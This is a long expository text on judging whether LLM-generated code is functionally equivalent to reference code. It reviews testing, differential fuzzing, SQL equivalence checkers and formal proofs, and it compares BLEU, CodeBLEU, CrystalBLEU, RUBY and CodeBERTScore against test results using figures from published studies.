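The simplest source of inputs is a fixed set of hand-written unit tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. These are quick to rerun after every change, but they cover only the cases that the people writing them thought of. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a C++ function that accepts an identifier only if it consists of exactly two capital letters and four digits. A model's Java translation looked for that pattern anywhere in the text. Both versions accept "AB1234" and reject "hello", so a tester would need an input like "AB12345" to see the difference.

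Differential testing gets the expected output by running the reference, so every input that the reference accepts can become a test. But any error in the reference becomes part of the standard.

Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, often by the thousand. A basic fuzzer produces random bytes, which would be useless for a function that expects a sorted list. In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) have a language model write a generator that turns the bytes into valid inputs. For a search function, the generator makes a sorted list of different integers and a number to look for, which is sometimes in the list and sometimes not. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends any errors back to the model to fix, allowing three attempts in all.

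The fuzzer then changes the bytes repeatedly, favouring changes that reach new code in either program. Tracking both programs is useful because a candidate can contain a special case that the reference lacks, such as a shortcut for very long lists. By default the tool stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds. It reports two programs as equivalent only if they behaved the same on every input tested.

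On 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, DIFUZZI found a difference for all the non-equivalent mutants and for 92% of the other non-equivalent pairs. The labels came from the benchmarks' own tests, so in the remaining 8% those tests had exposed a difference that the fuzzer missed. The fuzzer's inputs reached, on average, 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones, but inputs can run code without revealing every error in it.

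Dristi and Dwyer compare only return values or printed output, and they count two failures as agreement. Their tool could therefore accept a candidate that deletes a file the original keeps.

### How much agreement is worth

A counterexample settles the question if its input is in the domain, but agreement on a finite set of tests always leaves some chance of a missed difference. If two programs differ on a share *d* of inputs and a tester draws *n* of them independently at random, the chance of missing the difference is

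(1 − *d*)^*n*

| Share of inputs on which the programs differ | 10 tests miss it | 100 tests miss it | 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The reversed comparison is easy to catch. If a and b are random integers from 1 to 100, it differs from the reference on 99% of pairs, so a single test will almost certainly expose it. Ten random tests would miss a difference on 1% of inputs nine times out of ten, but 1,000 tests would miss it only about 4 times in 100,000.

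A tester can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how often two programs might differ. If they agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This is useful evidence, but users may supply quite different inputs, such as NaN, which a generator that draws only integers will never try.

Carefully chosen inputs can do much better than random ones. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, compare database queries such as one for people aged 34 or over and one for people over 34. Only someone aged exactly 34 reveals the difference, and a random integer between −2^63 and 2^63 would practically never be 34. Their generator therefore also inserts the constants that appear in the query, along with close neighbours such as 35. (Over 34 and at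 least 35 mean the same for whole numbers but not for decimals, so here too the verdict depends on the domain.)

### When more tests overturn a pass

HumanEval, a widely used benchmark for models that write code, has 164 Python tasks and originally averaged 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1 with a system called EvalPlus. They had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each task, then produced more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 tasks they also wrote rules to exclude invalid inputs.

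Many answers that had passed the original tests now failed. With one answer per task, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1%, which moved it ahead of ChatGPT. These models are now old, but the same answers were scored both times, so the drop shows how much the original tests had missed.

In one task, a function had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's answer sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. The original tests used shared elements such as 2 and 3, which happened to come out in order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6].

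The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When Liu and colleagues added just enough new tests to match the branch coverage of the full set, GPT-4's pass rate fell only to 86.0%. They then chose tests that also caught mutants of the reference solution and other models' wrong answers. This set averaged 16 tests per task and lowered GPT-4's pass rate to 78.0%, which was most of the drop seen with the full set.

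They also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's own reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of any month because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests used any of the seven affected dates in a year, and a test of ten random dates would miss the error about 82% of the time. Because a differential test only checks whether a candidate matches the reference, it would mark a correct candidate as wrong on these dates.

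Existing tests also miss errors when models rewrite code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to make Python programs faster or simpler without changing their behaviour. They ran each rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and found that 19% to 35% of rewrites, depending on the model, weren't equivalent to the original. These figures exclude 830 of the 4,368 rewrites, which timed out or failed to compile. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

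The result for the test suites is more lasting. Of the 933 rewrites that weren't equivalent, 202 (about 22%) passed every test in their benchmark. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed slightly more of them than the one with 8, perhaps because many of its tests follow the same path through the code.

### Database queries that agree by coincidence

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. The input to a SQL query is the whole database, so running two queries on one test database compares them on only one input, however many rows the database has.

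An incorrect query can easily pass by coincidence. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees earning more than 50,000 but omits that condition. The query still passes if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. In a case from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a model left out DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicate rows, and its query passed because the test database had no duplicates.

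Sometimes two queries are equivalent only if the data follows certain rules. *ETM* (2024) compares `count(dog_id)`, which skips rows where the ID is missing, with `count(*)`, which counts every row. The two counts always agree if the database forbids missing IDs. Otherwise, a missing ID can make them differ, just as NaN can with `max`.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such coincidences are on BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL. BIRD compares each generated query with a human-written reference by running both on a test database. *SpotIt* searched for another database, with up to five rows per table, on which the two queries would give different results. Under this check, the top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, a difference of 207 queries, and the system dropped from first to fourth among the ten tested. In one pair, one query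 counted examinations and the other counted patients, but both returned 2 on the test database.

The 207 queries aren't equivalent to their references but may still be correct. In a sample of 50 such queries, Klopfenstein and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the generated query in 26% of cases, to an ambiguous question in 10%, and to the reference in most of the others. So the lower score is a better measure of equivalence to the reference, but it probably understates how often the system answered the question correctly.

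Running queries on more databases reveals more differences between them. Zhong and colleagues made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition, to produce an average of 94 altered queries for each. Tests on a single database failed to distinguish 5% of these from the reference, while tests on 1,000 random databases failed to distinguish less than 1%. Some of the remaining queries were equivalent to the reference. For instance, asking for groups with more than one row is the same as asking for groups whose number of rows isn't one, because every group has at least one row.

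### Proving that two programs are equivalent

If there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. Two 8-bit integers have 65,536 possible combinations, which a computer can check in moments. Two 32-bit integers have about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take 585 years at a billion tests a second.

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose a checker could. Take any program *P* and input *x*, and write two more programs. One runs *P* on *x* and then returns 0, and the other returns 0 immediately. They are equivalent exactly when *P* finishes on *x*, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

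The theorem doesn't rule out a proof of equivalence for a particular pair of programs, or even a complete procedure for a restricted class. Many formal checkers use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. To compare `max` with the reference, the solver would search for two integers on which they return different values. If the solver shows that no such integers exist, the functions are equivalent for all integers, including untested ones.

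Klopfenstein and colleagues use a solver in this way for SQL, but their search has a size limit. If one query selects IDs above 1 and another selects IDs above 2, the solver finds that their results differ on a table with the single ID 2. If it finds no difference, it has shown only that the queries agree on databases up to the limit. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) warns that people often trust such a result too much. VeriEQL, the checker that *SpotIt* extends, had reported many query pairs as "checked", and in one test suite a fifth of these weren't equivalent. Two pairs differed only on databases with more than a thousand rows.

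For some simple queries, *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves how far a search has to go. Suppose one query lists each VIP customer's name once, and another lists a name once for every VIP customer who has it. They agree on every database with one row but differ as soon as two VIP customers share a name. In this class, any two queries that aren't equivalent must already differ on some database with at most

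2^*w* × |*Q*|

rows, where |*Q*| is the number of times a query refers to a table and *w* is the number of columns it uses that can add duplicate rows to the result. Here both are 1, so the limit is two rows, and a search that finds no difference up to that size is a proof.

Proofs about programs with loops are usually harder to find, but language models can now help. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar notation. The models had to match up parts of the two programs and state what held before and after each part. A checker then tested each claim and whether the claims fitted together. It accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models revised them using its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97%.

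One pair of programs shows what the checker adds. Both process a row of pixels, but one resets its variables at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly said they were equivalent, but its informal explanation wrongly claimed that the variables agreed between pixels, when one program could hold (0, 0) and the other (5, 0). In the formal version, the model had to describe the situation before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last one, and the checker accepted the result.

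All 200 pairs were equivalent and the languages were small, so we can't tell from these figures how often a model could prove something about a function that calls a web service or writes files. Tests are still more practical for most such code, but proof is worth trying when the code is self-contained and a rare error would be serious.

### What outputs leave out

Two programs that provably always return the same outputs can still differ in how they compute them, and one may be much slower. A simple recursive function for Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two) returns the same values as a short loop, but for the 50th number it makes about 40 billion calls, while the loop takes about 50 steps. Tests that stop at the 10th number would show no obvious difference. Three of the 18 defects that Liu and colleagues found in HumanEval's reference solutions were slow code of this general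 kind, so it makes sense to add a time limit and some large inputs to the tests.

Readability doesn't affect the outputs either. If a model replaces every variable name with a single letter, the program behaves the same but is harder to maintain. Dristi and Dwyer had asked for faster or simpler code, but their equivalence test didn't measure speed or simplicity.

Tests that compare only outputs also miss some security problems. One password check might compare two strings character by character and stop at the first mismatch, while another always examines every character. Both accept and reject the same passwords, but an attacker who can time the first precisely may be able to work out the password one character at a time.

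## BLEU and its code variants compared with test results

Researchers can run programs to check whether those with high BLEU scores are more likely to behave like their references. Most direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and used models much weaker than today's. BLEU hasn't changed, though, so it would give the same pair of programs the same score now.

### Why code is hard for n-gram counting

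Programmers can rename variables without changing what a function does. If a and b in `return a if a > b else b` become x and y, only four of the eight tokens still match, no pair of neighbouring tokens does, and BLEU is 0. Programmers can also choose a different algorithm for the same task. `sorted([a, b])[-1]` returns the larger of two integers by sorting them and taking the last one, without using a comparison sign.

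Unrelated programs, meanwhile, share a lot of boilerplate (standard phrases that the language or custom requires). Suppose the reference adds up numbers and a candidate prints them:

`for i in range(n): total += i`

`for i in range(n): print(i)`

BLEU is 0.63 because the two loops start the same way. The correct `max` version of the earlier function scored 0.

A single symbol can also decide what a program does. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, give an example from TransCoder, their model for translating functions between C++, Java and Python. A C++ function averages two integers with `(a + b) / 2`, which drops any fraction. TransCoder's first Python translation kept the `/`, which in Python keeps the fraction, so the average of 1 and 2 became 1.5 instead of 1. The accepted translation uses `//`. BLEU between the two Python lines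 is 0.71. (Even `//` isn't fully equivalent. If the numbers add up to −1, C++ returns 0 and Python returns −1.)

### A developer's ratings of migrated code

*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) compared BLEU with human ratings of code translated from Java to C#. The study used nine open-source projects that programmers had already ported by hand. For each translation model, a developer with more than eight years' experience scored 375 outputs against the hand-written versions, from 0 (useless) to 4 (the same functionality).

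The rank correlation between BLEU and these scores averaged 0.58 over three models. In one output, a misplaced brace split a call in two and the code didn't compile, but BLEU was 0.67. Another used a counter to loop through a list where the reference used C#'s `foreach`. The developer gave it full marks, but BLEU was 0.4.

Part of that low score came from tokenisation, because the program treated `IsSimilar(` as one token in the output and as two in the reference, which had a space before the bracket. The problem persists, and *CFCEval* (2025), which evaluates the security of generated code, had to change its tokeniser because whole lines without spaces were counted as single tokens.

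Tran and colleagues also rearranged one model's outputs without changing their BLEU scores, using a technique that Callison-Burch and colleagues had applied to sentences. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, which shows that two systems with equal BLEU can differ in quality. But one of the rearranged methods begins `public bool } String name )`, which a current model is very unlikely to write.

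Nobody ran any of this code. The developer gave 2,250 scores in about 45 hours, which leaves 72 seconds per score to read the Java original, the C# reference and the translation. Scores below 4 also depended on whether the developer would be willing to fix the code, so the scale mixes two questions. The 0.58 is therefore a correlation with one person's quick judgement, and some of the disagreement may come from the developer's mistakes.

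### Translations that pass tests

Lachaux and colleagues did run the code. They collected functions that a programming website had published in all three languages, generated ten random inputs for each, and counted a translation as correct if it returned the same output as the reference every time. They reported this pass rate beside BLEU and the share of translations identical to the reference:

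| Direction | Identical to reference | BLEU (0–100) | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

Requiring an identical copy would reject far too many good translations. In Lachaux and colleagues' results, BLEU and the pass rate rank the six translation directions in the same order, and their correlation is 0.98. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that BLEU "does not correlate well" with the pass rate.

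But that correlation is between six averages, so it is weak evidence about individual translations. Java and C++ have similar syntax, which probably makes translations between them closer to the reference and more often correct. The table is better evidence that BLEU doesn't measure how many programs work. From Java to C++, BLEU was 97 out of 100, yet 19% of the translations failed: 10.3% didn't compile, 7.5% returned a wrong output, and the rest crashed or ran out of time.

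BLEU was more clearly misleading for a later translation model. *Syntax and Domain Aware Model for Unsupervised Program Translation* (2023) reports that the model's translations matched the references less closely than TransCoder's but passed tests about as often, so TransCoder would have seemed clearly better on BLEU scores alone.

### Passing and failing answers to one problem

BLEU can show whether a program is equivalent to its reference only if it separates right answers from wrong ones on the same problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, examined this using Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They had Codex write many answers to each HumanEval problem, ran the tests, and computed each answer's BLEU score against the reference solution.

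"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" plots the BLEU scores of passing and failing answers to four randomly chosen problems. The two sets of scores overlap a good deal on all four. The paper also reports that programs that were not equivalent to the reference often had higher BLEU than programs that were, and concludes that a higher BLEU score may not mean more correct programs.

BLEU scores for passing and failing answers can overlap heavily and still help tell the two apart. Suppose passing answers average 0.5 and failing ones 0.4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AUC is then 0.76, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a threshold of 0.45 would accept 31% of the failing answers and reject 31% of the passing ones. Chen and colleagues reported no such numbers for Codex, so their plots show that BLEU makes errors but not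 how many.

Some of the passing answers were probably wrong too, since Liu and colleagues found many errors when they added tests to HumanEval. These wrong answers would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Score gaps and programmers' grades

Researchers who only want to rank code models could accept errors on single programs if these cancelled out in the average. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, asked how far apart two models' scores have to be before programmers agree that one model is better. Their main dataset, CoNaLa, contains short Python tasks from Stack Overflow, most with a one-line solution. Programmers graded the outputs of five models from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with an average of 4.5 grades for each output. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

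| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | chrF | Programmers' grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| tranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| tranX, more training data | 31.5 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| The same, with reranked outputs | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

BLEU scored Codex level with the best version of tranX, an older model, although programmers graded Codex almost 20 points higher. CodeBLEU ranked Codex highest but scored the baseline and the first tranX model only 2 points apart, while programmers graded them 18 points apart. chrF, which counts runs of characters, ranked the models in the same order as the programmers did.

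Five models are too few to say what size of gap matters. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore made synthetic ones by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's worst outputs with better ones from other models, or its best outputs with worse ones. This gave 81 models and more than 3,000 pairs. They then took the pairs for which a metric found a statistically significant difference and counted how often the programmers' grades didn't confirm it:

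| Gap in the metric's score | BLEU | CodeBLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

They recommend a gap of at least 5 points on this dataset for 95% certainty. By their own figures, that gap is enough for chrF but not for BLEU, which was still wrong on 12% of the pairs that were 5 to 10 points apart.

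Their second dataset consists of Python classes describing cards in the game Hearthstone, and for it they recommend a gap of at least 2 points. BLEU again does worse than the advice suggests. Human graders did not confirm 24% of its gaps of 2 to 4 points and 27% of its gaps above 4. All 29 models in this test came from two originals that the graders couldn't reliably tell apart, so many of the unconfirmed gaps are probably cases where BLEU favoured one model and people saw no real difference.

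The pairs in both tests are far from independent because they reuse the same outputs in different mixtures. The grades also measure helpfulness, and nobody ran tests on the programs. Evtikhiev and colleagues did not try to judge metrics on single programs, which they thought would take at least 15 grades per program.

They also explain why an average BLEU score doesn't show what share of programs are correct. For a task that required joining a list of strings, the baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join them but still scored 48 out of 100. A model whose outputs were all this bad and scored about 50 would have about the same average as one whose outputs scored 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, but the second model would solve at least half the tasks.

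### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU by adding information about the structure of code. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- BLEU_weight counts single tokens only, and gives keywords such as `return` and `if` five times the weight of other tokens.
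- Match_ast is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate. A syntax tree shows how a program's expressions fit inside one another. Ren and colleagues remove its leaves, which hold the names, before comparing.
- Match_df is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate. Each link records which variable another variable's value comes from. The metric first renames the variables in order of appearance, so the programmer's choice of names doesn't matter.

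Ren and colleagues first set all four weights to 0.25, then recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which give structure more influence.

CodeBLEU's additions to BLEU solve some problems. In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, two functions differ only in the name of a variable, and they score 75.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 88.0 on CodeBLEU. In another, a function returns x where the reference returns y. BLEU is 95.5 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from a different variable.

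A reversed comparison gets past both structural parts. The sign is a leaf of the syntax tree, so removing the leaves removes it. Data-flow links record where values come from and not how the program compares them. By these definitions, the three candidates for `return a if a > b else b` score as follows:

| | Comparison reversed | Variables renamed | `return max(a, b)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
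| BLEU_weight | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Match_ast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match_df | 1 | 1 | at most 1 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.70 | at most 0.39 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.945 | 0.88 | at most 0.46 |
| Equivalent? | No | Yes | Yes, for integers |

The only candidate that returns the wrong number has the highest score. The recommended weights raise its score further, because they give 80% of the total to the two parts that cannot detect the reversed comparison. Renaming the variables lowers the score more than reversing the comparison does, because BLEU still makes up a tenth of the score, even though CodeBLEU was designed to tolerate new names.

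CodeBLEU also fails to distinguish the two lines of arithmetic that got a perfect BLEU score despite doing their steps in a different order. Their syntax trees are identical without the leaves, and in both lines every new value of x comes from the previous one, so CodeBLEU is 1.

Ren and colleagues validated CodeBLEU against human ratings and ran no tests. Ten judges rated outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks. Across systems, CodeBLEU's correlation with the average rating was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. Each correlation covers only three or four systems, so a high value is easy to get if the systems clearly differ in quality. On one task, fixing bugs in Java functions, the number of exact matches correlated with the ratings better than either metric, at 0.999.

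Their results also show that a CodeBLEU threshold doesn't carry over from one task to another. A bug-fixing system with a CodeBLEU of 80.8 and a BLEU of 90.4 had an average rating of 1.4 out of 5, while a system translating Java to C# with a CodeBLEU of 82.7 had a rating of 4.0. This is probably because a faulty function already looks almost the same as its repaired version, so a system can score well without fixing the bug.

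RUBY, which Tran and colleagues proposed after finding fault with BLEU, relies more on program structure. It compares graphs of how the steps in each program depend on one another. If it can't build both graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that fails too, it compares tokens. RUBY's correlation with their developer's ratings averaged 0.78, compared with 0.58 for BLEU. The graph comparison alone reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, but only on outputs complete enough to produce a graph, which made up 75 to 239 of each model's 375 outputs.

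This advantage didn't hold up on the CoNaLa tasks. Across all pairs of models, including those a metric couldn't separate, RUBY disagreed with programmers 19% of the time, BLEU 18%, CodeBLEU 17% and plain chrF 8%. CoNaLa's one-line programs have little structure for RUBY and CodeBLEU to compare, but both also did worse than chrF on the longer Hearthstone classes.

### CrystalBLEU

CrystalBLEU deals with boilerplate. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) starts from the observation that code is wordier than natural language and has stricter syntax, which affects BLEU scores. The metric ignores the n-grams that occur most often in a large collection of code. If *S*_k is the set of the *k* most frequent n-grams, the precision for each *n* becomes

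*p*_n = (clipped matches outside *S*_k) / (candidate n-grams outside *S*_k)

The rest of the calculation is the same as for BLEU, as the formula in Naik shows. For the two loops that add up and print numbers, the score falls from 0.63 to 0 if *S*_k contains every n-gram in `for i in range(n):`, because nothing that remains in the candidate matches the reference. This is an improvement on BLEU, and it needs no parser, so it works for any programming language and for code that doesn't compile.

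Leaving out common n-grams barely changes the score for the reversed comparison. If the ignored n-grams include `return`, `if` and `else` as single tokens and nothing else from that line, the unigram precision falls from 7/8 to 4/5 and the score from 0.50 to 0.49. The `max` version stays at 0, because ignoring n-grams can't create matches between two different ways of writing a function.

An evaluator also has to choose *k* and a collection of code in which to count n-grams. The documentation of the *CrystalBLEU* program describes combining n-grams of all four lengths in one list and taking the 500 most common. Naik used 50. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write driving scenarios for testing cars, used 500 and reports a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. Two CrystalBLEU scores are comparable only if both of these choices match, along with the many settings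 BLEU already has.

The main evidence for CrystalBLEU is its "distinguishability", which *David vs. Goliath* describes as the ratio of scores for equivalent pairs to scores for different pairs. CrystalBLEU has a higher ratio than BLEU or CodeBLEU. But the ratio doesn't show what share of pairs a metric would misclassify at any threshold, and it can be high simply because different pairs score close to zero. A metric that averages 0.10 for equivalent pairs and 0.02 for different pairs has a ratio of 5. One that averages 0.8 and 0.4 has a ratio of only 2, but it might make fewer mistakes if its scores vary little around those averages.

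### Similarity as a measure of editing effort

Similarity scores can reasonably be defended on grounds other than equivalence. A programmer using an AI assistant often treats its code as a draft, and a draft with one mistake can be more useful than no draft. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of removing the `None` values from a Python dictionary. One attempt filters the entries with `if v`, which also removes zeros and empty strings. Another lists all the values. Both fail, but the first needs only a more exact condition.

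*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney et al., 2023) tested this idea with 49 professional programmers and analysed the ratings from 46. Each programmer saw 12 HumanEval problems, each with a reference solution and an answer from one of five models. They rated whether the two programs were equivalent, how useful the answer would be as a starting point, and how much work it would take to correct.

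Usefulness correlated very closely with low effort (0.94) and somewhat less with perceived equivalence (0.87). Programmers found 75 of the 77 answers that passed the tests useful, and 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) at least somewhat useful.

This supports measuring effort, but it isn't much of a defence of BLEU:

| Measure | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.61 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
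| BLEU | 0.36 |

Edit similarity is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program and subtracted from 1. Passing the tests was a better predictor than BLEU even of effort (0.62 versus 0.39).

The correlation between BLEU and passing the tests was only 0.19. It would probably be higher on ordinary answers, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose two-thirds of their problems from those where tests and edit similarity disagreed about the largest model's answer, and such cases made up only about 30% of the benchmark. The effort ratings are estimates, since nobody corrected the code. The same person also rated usefulness and effort one after the other, which may have made the two ratings agree more.

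The best predictor of usefulness combined tests with similarity. Dibia and colleagues gave an answer a score of 1 if it passed the tests and its edit similarity if it failed, which raised the correlation to 0.70. This makes sense because a correct program keeps its full score however much it differs from the reference, while a wrong one gets credit only for being close to working code.

Some recent evaluations also report similarity and execution results separately. *David vs. Goliath* reports CrystalBLEU, the share of generated driving scenarios that compile, and the share that produce a simulation. A scenario can run and still describe the wrong traffic situation. When no test checks for the right situation, similarity to a reference scenario is at least some evidence of it, although a scenario with "left" in place of "right" would still score well.

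Code metrics may be better suited to detecting plagiarism than to testing equivalence, because plagiarism depends on whether one program was derived from another. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) applies CrystalBLEU, RUBY and other code metrics to this task. A student who copies a function and reverses one comparison has still copied it, so a high score would be correct here, even though it would be misleading in a test of equivalence.

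## Embedding similarity compared with test results

Embedding metrics can give credit to a correct program that shares few tokens with its reference, such as `return max(a, b)`, which scored 0 on BLEU. This helps in judging equivalence only if the programs that get such credit mostly work. To check this, some researchers compare generated programs with a reference and then run them. Others test whether the embedding of a written description is closer to those of correct programs or faulty ones.

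### How CodeBERTScore works

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapts BERTScore to code. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate version of CodeBERT further on each of five languages: Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript. The metric puts the task description in front of each program, so that the description influences the token vectors, and then discards the description's own vectors. It also discards punctuation such as brackets and commas.

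The metric then pairs each remaining token with its closest counterpart in the other program, as BERTScore does, to get a precision *P* and a recall *R*. Zhou and colleagues combine the two either in the usual *F*₁ score or in a version that gives recall more weight:

*F*₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

Suppose we compare `return max(a, b)` with the reference `return a if a > b else b`, and that `max` has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its best match, `if` and `else` have 0.7 with theirs, and the other tokens match perfectly. Then *P* is 0.95, *R* is 0.91 and *F*₃ is 0.92, which is much better than BLEU's 0.

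The reversed comparison still scores higher. Zhou and colleagues discard punctuation but keep arithmetic operators. Read literally, their rule drops `<` and `>`, so the remaining tokens are identical in the two programs. The score is below 1 only because the changed sign slightly alters the contextual vectors of neighbouring tokens.

"CodeBERTScore: Evaluating Code Generation with Pretrained Models of Code" presents `shutil.rmtree(folder)` and `os.rmdir(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder, and CodeBERTScore matches the tokens of one with those of the other. The two calls are related but not functionally equivalent, because the first deletes the folder with everything in it, while the second raises an error unless the folder is empty.

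### The evidence that it beats BLEU

Zhou and colleagues tested the metric on answers that Codex had written to HumanEval problems in four languages. They measured how well each metric's ranking of the answers agreed with the test results, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ:

| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
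| chrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CodeBERTScore beats BLEU and CodeBLEU in all four languages. It doesn't clearly beat METEOR, an older metric that matches words and favours recall. METEOR is slightly ahead in two languages and slightly behind in the other two, and the standard deviations of CodeBERTScore's results are between 0.05 and 0.09. Zhou and colleagues also tuned CodeBERTScore by choosing the network layer separately for each language, which METEOR doesn't allow.

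Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. The formula used here leaves out ties, so a τ of 0.42 for Python means that CodeBERTScore ranked the passing answer above the failing one in about 71% of pairs, compared with about 70% for BLEU. The difference is larger in C++, with 66% for CodeBERTScore and 56% for BLEU.

CodeBERTScore had a clearer lead when the metrics were correlated with the programmers' grades for the short CoNaLa tasks. Its τ was 0.517, compared with 0.470 for chrF and 0.374 for BLEU. The programmers graded how helpful the code was, not how it behaved.

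Zhou and colleagues also reported that CodeBERTScore had a distinguishability of 9.56 on Java programs, compared with 5.96 for CrystalBLEU, but they explained why readers should ignore this result. Distinguishability is a ratio of average scores, and raising every CodeBERTScore to a high power increased it to 120,000 without changing the order of any pairs.

### Naik's audit of ten models

Naik compared several metrics with test results on ten language models' answers to the 164 problems in HumanEval and 257 in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The correlation with passing the tests was only 0.16 for CodeBERTScore and 0.10 for BERTScore. For edit similarity, which just counts character changes, it was 0.19.

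If scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 here would mean an AUC of about 0.59. (The real scores bunch together near the top with a long tail below, so this is a rough translation.)

The two studies' results differ partly because Zhou and colleagues compared answers only with other answers to the same problem, while Naik pooled all the problems. In Naik's pool, a correct answer to one problem could score lower than a wrong answer to another, perhaps because the second problem has an obvious way to start. An evaluator who applies one threshold to a whole benchmark compares answers across problems, as Naik did.

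CodeBERTScore agreed much better with what Naik calls editing effort (τ = 0.72). Naik calculated this effort as edit similarity, without having anyone edit code, so the result means that CodeBERTScore ranks programs much as a count of character changes does. Programmers in the study by Dibia and colleagues tended to find answers with higher edit similarity more useful, so CodeBERTScore may well be a fair guide to how much work a draft needs, though this evidence is only indirect.

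Naik also renamed variables, which doesn't affect behaviour. Giving the candidate's variables generic names lowered the average CodeBERTScore from 0.879 to 0.847. Renaming the variables in both programs instead raised it to 0.904. The ranking of answers barely changed, but a shift of 0.03 could easily move a program across a threshold.

### A scale that starts near 0.8

Naik's HumanEval results include these models:

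| Model | Problems solved | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore (*F*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 1.8% | 0.835 | 0.705 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 2.4% | 0.858 | 0.737 |
| StarChat2-15B | 36.6% | 0.570 | 0.500 |
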